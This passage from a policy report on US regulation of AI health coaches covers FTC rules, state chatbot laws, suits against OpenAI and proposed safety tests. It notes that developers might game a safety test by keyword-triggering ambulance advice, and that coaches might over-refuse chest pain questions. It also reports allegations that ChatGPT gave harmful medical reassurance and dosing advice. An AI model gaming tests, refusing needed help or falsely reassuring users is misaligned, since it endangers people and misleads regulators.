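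The FTC could still object to a claim that uses the FDA's approved wellness wording, such as "may help to reduce the risk of" a disease. FTC staff write that "may" and "helps" are too vague to qualify a weakly supported claim, and that public health recommendations alone are not enough support. In one example, a company advertises online brain training by citing a medical institution's advice to keep the mind active. The advice is genuine, but the company still needs evidence that its own program works.

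The guidance also discusses whether a company that advertises a "clinically tested ingredient" needs to test the finished drink. The same question could arise if the maker of a coach advertised the foundation model's score on a medical benchmark.

Some industry lawyers think the FTC has gone too far. Kelley Drye's *Misguided* argues that the 2022 guidance replaced a flexible standard with one that only randomized trials can meet. This slightly overstates the change, because FTC staff still accept good observational studies when experts accept them and a trial isn't feasible. But even a modest trial is expensive for a small company.

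The FTC does not approve health claims in advance. Frankfurt Kurnit's *AI Powered Detection App Gets FTC Scrutiny* describes a case in which FTC staff questioned HeHealth, a company with an AI app for detecting sexually transmitted infections. HeHealth agreed to shut the app down, remove the advertising, delete customers' data and give some customers refunds.

In the case of the man with chest pain, the evidence the FTC could ask for would depend largely on the company's advertising. If the company had promised that its coach "spots warning signs early", the FTC could ask for evidence of that, but if it had promised only better sleep, the FTC could ask for evidence about sleep. The guidance also requires companies to disclose serious risks of a product's customary use, even when they make no safety claim. By that reasoning, a company whose own tests showed the 2% failure rate might have to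 warn users, but one that never ran the tests would have nothing to disclose.

### Data breaches and companion chatbots

The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) requires companies that keep personal health records but fall outside HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, to notify the people affected and the FTC after a breach. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Finalizes Modifications to Broaden the Applicability of the Health Breach Notification* explains that the amended rule covers many health apps and that sharing data without authorization counts as a breach even when it is deliberate. If a breach affects 500 or more residents of a state, the company must also notify the news media.

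If the company leaked the man's conversation to an advertiser, it would probably have to report the leak, but it would not have to report that the advice in the conversation was wrong.

In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots, which behave like friends or confidants, including how the companies evaluate safety, especially for children and teenagers. According to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*, the FTC asked how the companies test for and monitor negative effects before and after release. The inquiry sets no standard for those tests and isn't about symptoms or fitness advice, but the FTC could send similar questions to the makers of health coaches.

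### State chatbot laws

Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025, and MLex reports that it prohibits unlicensed AI therapy chatbots. Nevada passed a similar law the same year, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. A company that offers its chatbot as a therapist in Illinois is therefore breaking the law, however well the chatbot performs. It is less clear whether the Illinois law covers chatbots that offer support for ordinary stress, and their status under the FDA's wellness policy is also less clear.

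Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots is more permissive. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* describes the law as allowing limited use under disclosure and privacy conditions. Testing is voluntary, but companies get a defense against some claims if they adopt a detailed safety policy that covers testing before and after release, and carry out that testing properly.

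California has two relevant laws, both in force since January 2026. SB 243 covers companion chatbots. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns of damages fixed by statute and possible class actions, and Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) calls SB 243 the first state AI law that lets private individuals sue. The other law, section 4999.9 of the Business and Professions Code, bars an AI product from implying that a licensed human professional is providing its advice. It would prohibit calling a coach "Dr. Sleep, MD" but might not prohibit a coach that claims no title from confidently explaining chest pain.

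The table shows what each law requires of the companies it covers.

| Law | Testing | Disclosure | Crisis referral | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, AI therapy | No | Patient consent for some uses by therapists | No | No |
| Utah, mental health chatbots | Voluntary, as part of a legal defense | Yes | Voluntary, as part of the same defense | No |
| California, companion chatbots | No | Yes | Yes, for suicide and self-harm | Yearly counts of crisis referrals from July 2027, but not of injuries |
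| California, implied licenses | No | No, but the product may not imply a license | No | No |

None of the four would have required the coach to recognize the man's heart attack. He wasn't asking for therapy or considering suicide, and the coach never claimed to be a doctor.

Other states have followed California. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, counted 11 states with chatbot laws in June 2026. Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* later compared laws from 12 states, all of which require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI. Most of these laws apply only to humanlike chatbots that sustain a relationship, which might include a coach that remembers its user and writes every morning. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader and cover chatbots that simulate human conversation, with exceptions for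 business and other narrow uses.

MLex noted in October 2025 that none of that year's chatbot laws required risk assessments or audits. States have since begun to set different duties for different uses, including health, according to *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*. A California bill, AB 1988, would make a companion chatbot pause after repeated signs of crisis until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. The bill was still in a Senate committee, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*.

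### Lawsuits over medical advice

The man could also sue for product liability, arguing that the coach's defective design or lack of an adequate warning caused his injury. Several families and former users have brought such cases against OpenAI over ChatGPT.

The closest case to his is that of Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o diagnosed him with a nervous system disorder and advised him to stay in a recliner and avoid movement. On July 13, 2025, hours after ChatGPT told him that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous", he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the lungs by blood clots. His doctors thought immobility had probably caused it.

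According to the complaint, when Winters asked about numbness in his thigh in October 2024, ChatGPT told him when to seek care and recommended seeing a health professional. The complaint alleges that such reminders became rarer as the conversations grew longer and more personal. If that is accurate, a safety test made up of single questions could have missed the problem.

No court has decided whether these allegations are true. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

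Winters also argues that OpenAI practiced medicine without a license. Under California law, breaking a safety statute can create a presumption of negligence, which would require OpenAI to show that it took reasonable care. One weakness in his argument is that he relies on section 4999.9, which took effect almost six months after he was injured. The older ban on unlicensed practice was already in force, but a court would have to apply it to software.

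ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026) lists what Winters wants besides money, including fixed refusals to diagnose or treat, conversations that end automatically in medical emergencies, and a pause on ChatGPT Health until independent auditors have examined it. Ending the conversation would have stopped the coach from reassuring the man with chest pain, but only if the coach had recognized the emergency. The coach would also need to tell him to call an ambulance before the conversation ended.

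Other suits concern medicines and drugs:

- Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died of a seizure. Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reports the family's claim that ChatGPT had coached her to lower her dose.
- David Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and doses before he was hospitalized with mental health problems, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.
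- A suit over Sam Nelson's fatal overdose alleges that ChatGPT recommended drugs and doses, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports.

The risk of large damages gives companies a reason to make their coaches safer, but it may also discourage testing, because a record of a 2% failure rate would help the man's lawyers. Utah's defense is useful partly because it gives companies a reason to test anyway.

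### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws since December 2025, when an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them. In February 2026 the White House told Utah legislators that the state's AI Transparency Act was "an unfixable bill", according to Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation*. In March it asked Congress for a national standard that would impose minimal burdens.

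The FTC published a draft policy statement on July 1. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains the draft's main idea, that a company may deceive users if it secretly steers a model away from a correct answer. The FTC (2026) also argued that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. Colorado had already replaced that act with a weaker one.

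None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted on November 29. Therefore, state chatbot laws generally remain enforceable unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, could matter more for coaches. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state that wanted to test coaches and collect reports of harm would have to regulate at least one of these. The bill preserves state rules for deployers, the companies that put AI to use. A startup whose coach runs on a rented model might count as a deployer, while a company that builds its own model, such as OpenAI, might count as a developer. States could then have more power over the startup. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the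 bill's two sponsors, has since called for a version that would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal law does.

### Five proposals for closing the gap

The table applies five proposals to the coach that reassures the man with chest pain.

| Proposal | Could it find the mistake? | Main cost | Who could enforce it | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify by what the coach does | Only if testing follows classification | Device compliance for the maker | FDA | Not to consider design; yes to ignore intended use |
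| Light tier | Yes, if the test has enough cases like his | A shared test and complaint handling | FDA or a state agency | Yes for software the Act excludes |
| Independent certification | Yes, if the certifier retests after updates | Certifier's fees | Certifier; FTC for false claims | Only if compulsory |
| Published test results | Yes, if the company reports chest pain separately | Running and explaining tests | FTC for false results | Only if compulsory |
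| Researcher access | Yes, after release | Privacy protection and staff time | A privacy or consumer agency | Only if compulsory |

#### Classifying a coach by what it does

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, want the FDA to consider a chatbot's design and actual use as well as its maker's claims. FDA staff could do this by sending a coach several hundred realistic messages about symptoms. If the coach regularly told people what was wrong with them, staff would treat that as evidence of a device function. A reply such as "You have pulled a muscle" would count, even from an app sold to help with sleep.

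The FDA could begin under its existing rules on intended use, but Congress would have to change the Act before the agency could ignore intent altogether. The FDA would also have to decide how often a coach must diagnose users before it counts as a device, because a coach that diagnoses one user in 10,000 after a long argument is different from one that does so whenever someone asks.

A rule that classifies coaches as devices if they interpret symptoms could also cover a coach that correctly recognizes a heart attack, not just one that misses it. Unless the rule exempted advice to get emergency help, a company might respond by making its coach refuse to discuss chest pain at all.

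#### A light tier

Lawmakers could instead create lighter duties for wellness coaches that give individual advice. The company would not need FDA clearance, but it would have to register its coach, run a standard safety test before release and after major updates, and report serious harm.

Parts of this idea already have support. The FDA's outside advisers wanted mandatory incident reporting for therapy chatbots. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked for requirements that rise gradually with risk, though it was commenting on devices and did not ask for new duties on wellness products.

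The standard test would need to cover many kinds of emergency, with enough cases of each to detect uncommon failures. With 20 independent cases of someone explaining away dangerous chest pain, a coach that fails 2% of the time has only a 33% chance of failing at least once. With 300 such cases, the chance is 99.8%, with about six failures expected. The test also needs harmless cases to show how often the coach makes unnecessary referrals. The Chamber has asked the FDA to weigh the harm from these as well as from missed referrals.

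Incident reports would catch some of what the test missed. Suppose 2,000 users a year have dangerous chest pain and suggest a harmless cause to the coach. The coach falsely reassures about 40 of them, and perhaps two families complain. Those complaints are enough to make the company look at similar conversations.

The FDA could adopt part of this tier without Congress. For coaches that meet the definition of a device but fall under the agency's wellness policy, it could start enforcing registration and the device reporting rule while leaving the other requirements unenforced. It could not do this for software that the Act excludes. A state could cover both kinds of coach, unless Congress prevents it.

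#### Independent certification

A certifier would test the coach with its own cases and, if the coach passed, let the company display a certification mark. ArentFox Schiff advises developers of consumer health tools to commission independent audits, and Winters wants an audit before ChatGPT Health continues. An auditor with access to the system prompt and earlier test results could find problems that an ordinary tester would miss.

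Companies could start seeking certification voluntarily now, and the FTC could act against one that falsely advertised a certificate. But the company pays the certifier and may choose a lenient one. An update could also make the certificate misleading. If the company passed in March and changed its foundation model in April, the man would be using an untested version of the coach in May. A certificate should therefore name the version tested and expire when the company makes a major change.

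Voluntary certification would probably attract the more careful companies first. It would do little about a company that already suspected its coach would fail.

#### Published results

Some researchers who want licensing exams for medical AI also want the results published. Publishing would cost little for a company that already runs tests, and it would let outsiders compare coaches. OpenAI already publishes health scores for its models.

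An overall safety score can hide a high failure rate in one type of emergency. The company could truthfully report that 99.5% of 10,000 test replies were safe, but its 50 failures might include six in 300 conversations about chest pain, a more worrying failure rate of 2%. A useful report would give the number of cases and failures for each type of emergency, the exact version of the coach tested, and every attempt at the test. The FTC could challenge false results as deceptive, but it would find it harder to challenge a report that left out the worst category.

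#### Researcher access

Filippo Menczer has complained that no independent researcher can measure the consequences of bad health advice. Another proposal would therefore have the company let approved researchers study real conversations in a secure system. They could search for mentions of chest pain, find most of the 40 false reassurances and see how people described their symptoms. With users' consent, they could also ask what happened afterwards.

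Studying records of users' conversations could reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but only after users had received the advice. Privacy is the hardest problem. People tell coaches about pregnancies, addictions and mental illness, and removing their names may not hide who they are. Sharing such records without authorization could itself count as a breach under the FTC's breach rule. Researchers would probably need to rely on volunteers, who may differ from other users.

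### Objections to wider regulation

New rules would be harder on small companies. Suppose three clinicians each spend 20 minutes writing and checking each of 300 chest pain cases. At $150 an hour, that costs $45,000, which is trivial for Google but might not be for a startup. If 50 companies shared the cases, each would pay $900 for them, plus the cost of running and grading the test. Regulators could also postpone some duties until a coach has a certain number of users, though a coach with few users can still hurt someone.

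A more serious concern is that people could lose cheap advice. MultiState notes that people use chatbots at any hour as low-cost emotional support, often inside wellness apps. If a company stops answering difficult questions, some users may ask nobody at all, and regulators should count those people when they judge a rule. They also shouldn't assume that every answer helps, given the Oxford study's results. The case for keeping advice easy to get is strongest for everyday questions about sleep and exercise, and weakest when a delay in getting care could kill someone.

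Developers may also learn to pass the test without making the coach safer. For example, the company could instruct its coach to recommend an ambulance whenever a user writes "chest pain". The coach would then pass the obvious cases but still miss the man who wrote that his chest felt tight. Using new, secret cases would make this harder. The body running the test could publish cases after retiring them, so that companies could check whether the grading was fair.

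Free speech may be the hardest legal objection to a government test of health advice. The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that its draft policy would make the agency decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. EFF called this a prior restraint, meaning a government limit on speech before publication. The policy concerned ideological bias, and people agree far less about politics than doctors do about medical emergencies such as heart attacks. But a test of health advice would still need official right answers, and those would be difficult to defend on disputed questions such as which diet is best.

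The proposals differ in their risk of a free-speech challenge. A rule that forbids a coach to answer until it passes a test limits speech most directly. A rule that requires a company to publish test results would make it disclose facts about its own product, which companies can also challenge as compelled speech. Registration and incident reports would not restrict what the coach says. A compulsory test would be easier to defend if it covered only emergencies on which clinicians broadly agree.

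Courts have not settled how far these arguments protect a chatbot's answers. In May 2025 a federal trial court in Florida let a suit over a teenager's death proceed against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company. ArentFox Schiff reports that the court rejected the company's First Amendment defense. The ruling came early in the case and does not bind courts in other states. Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families in January 2026.
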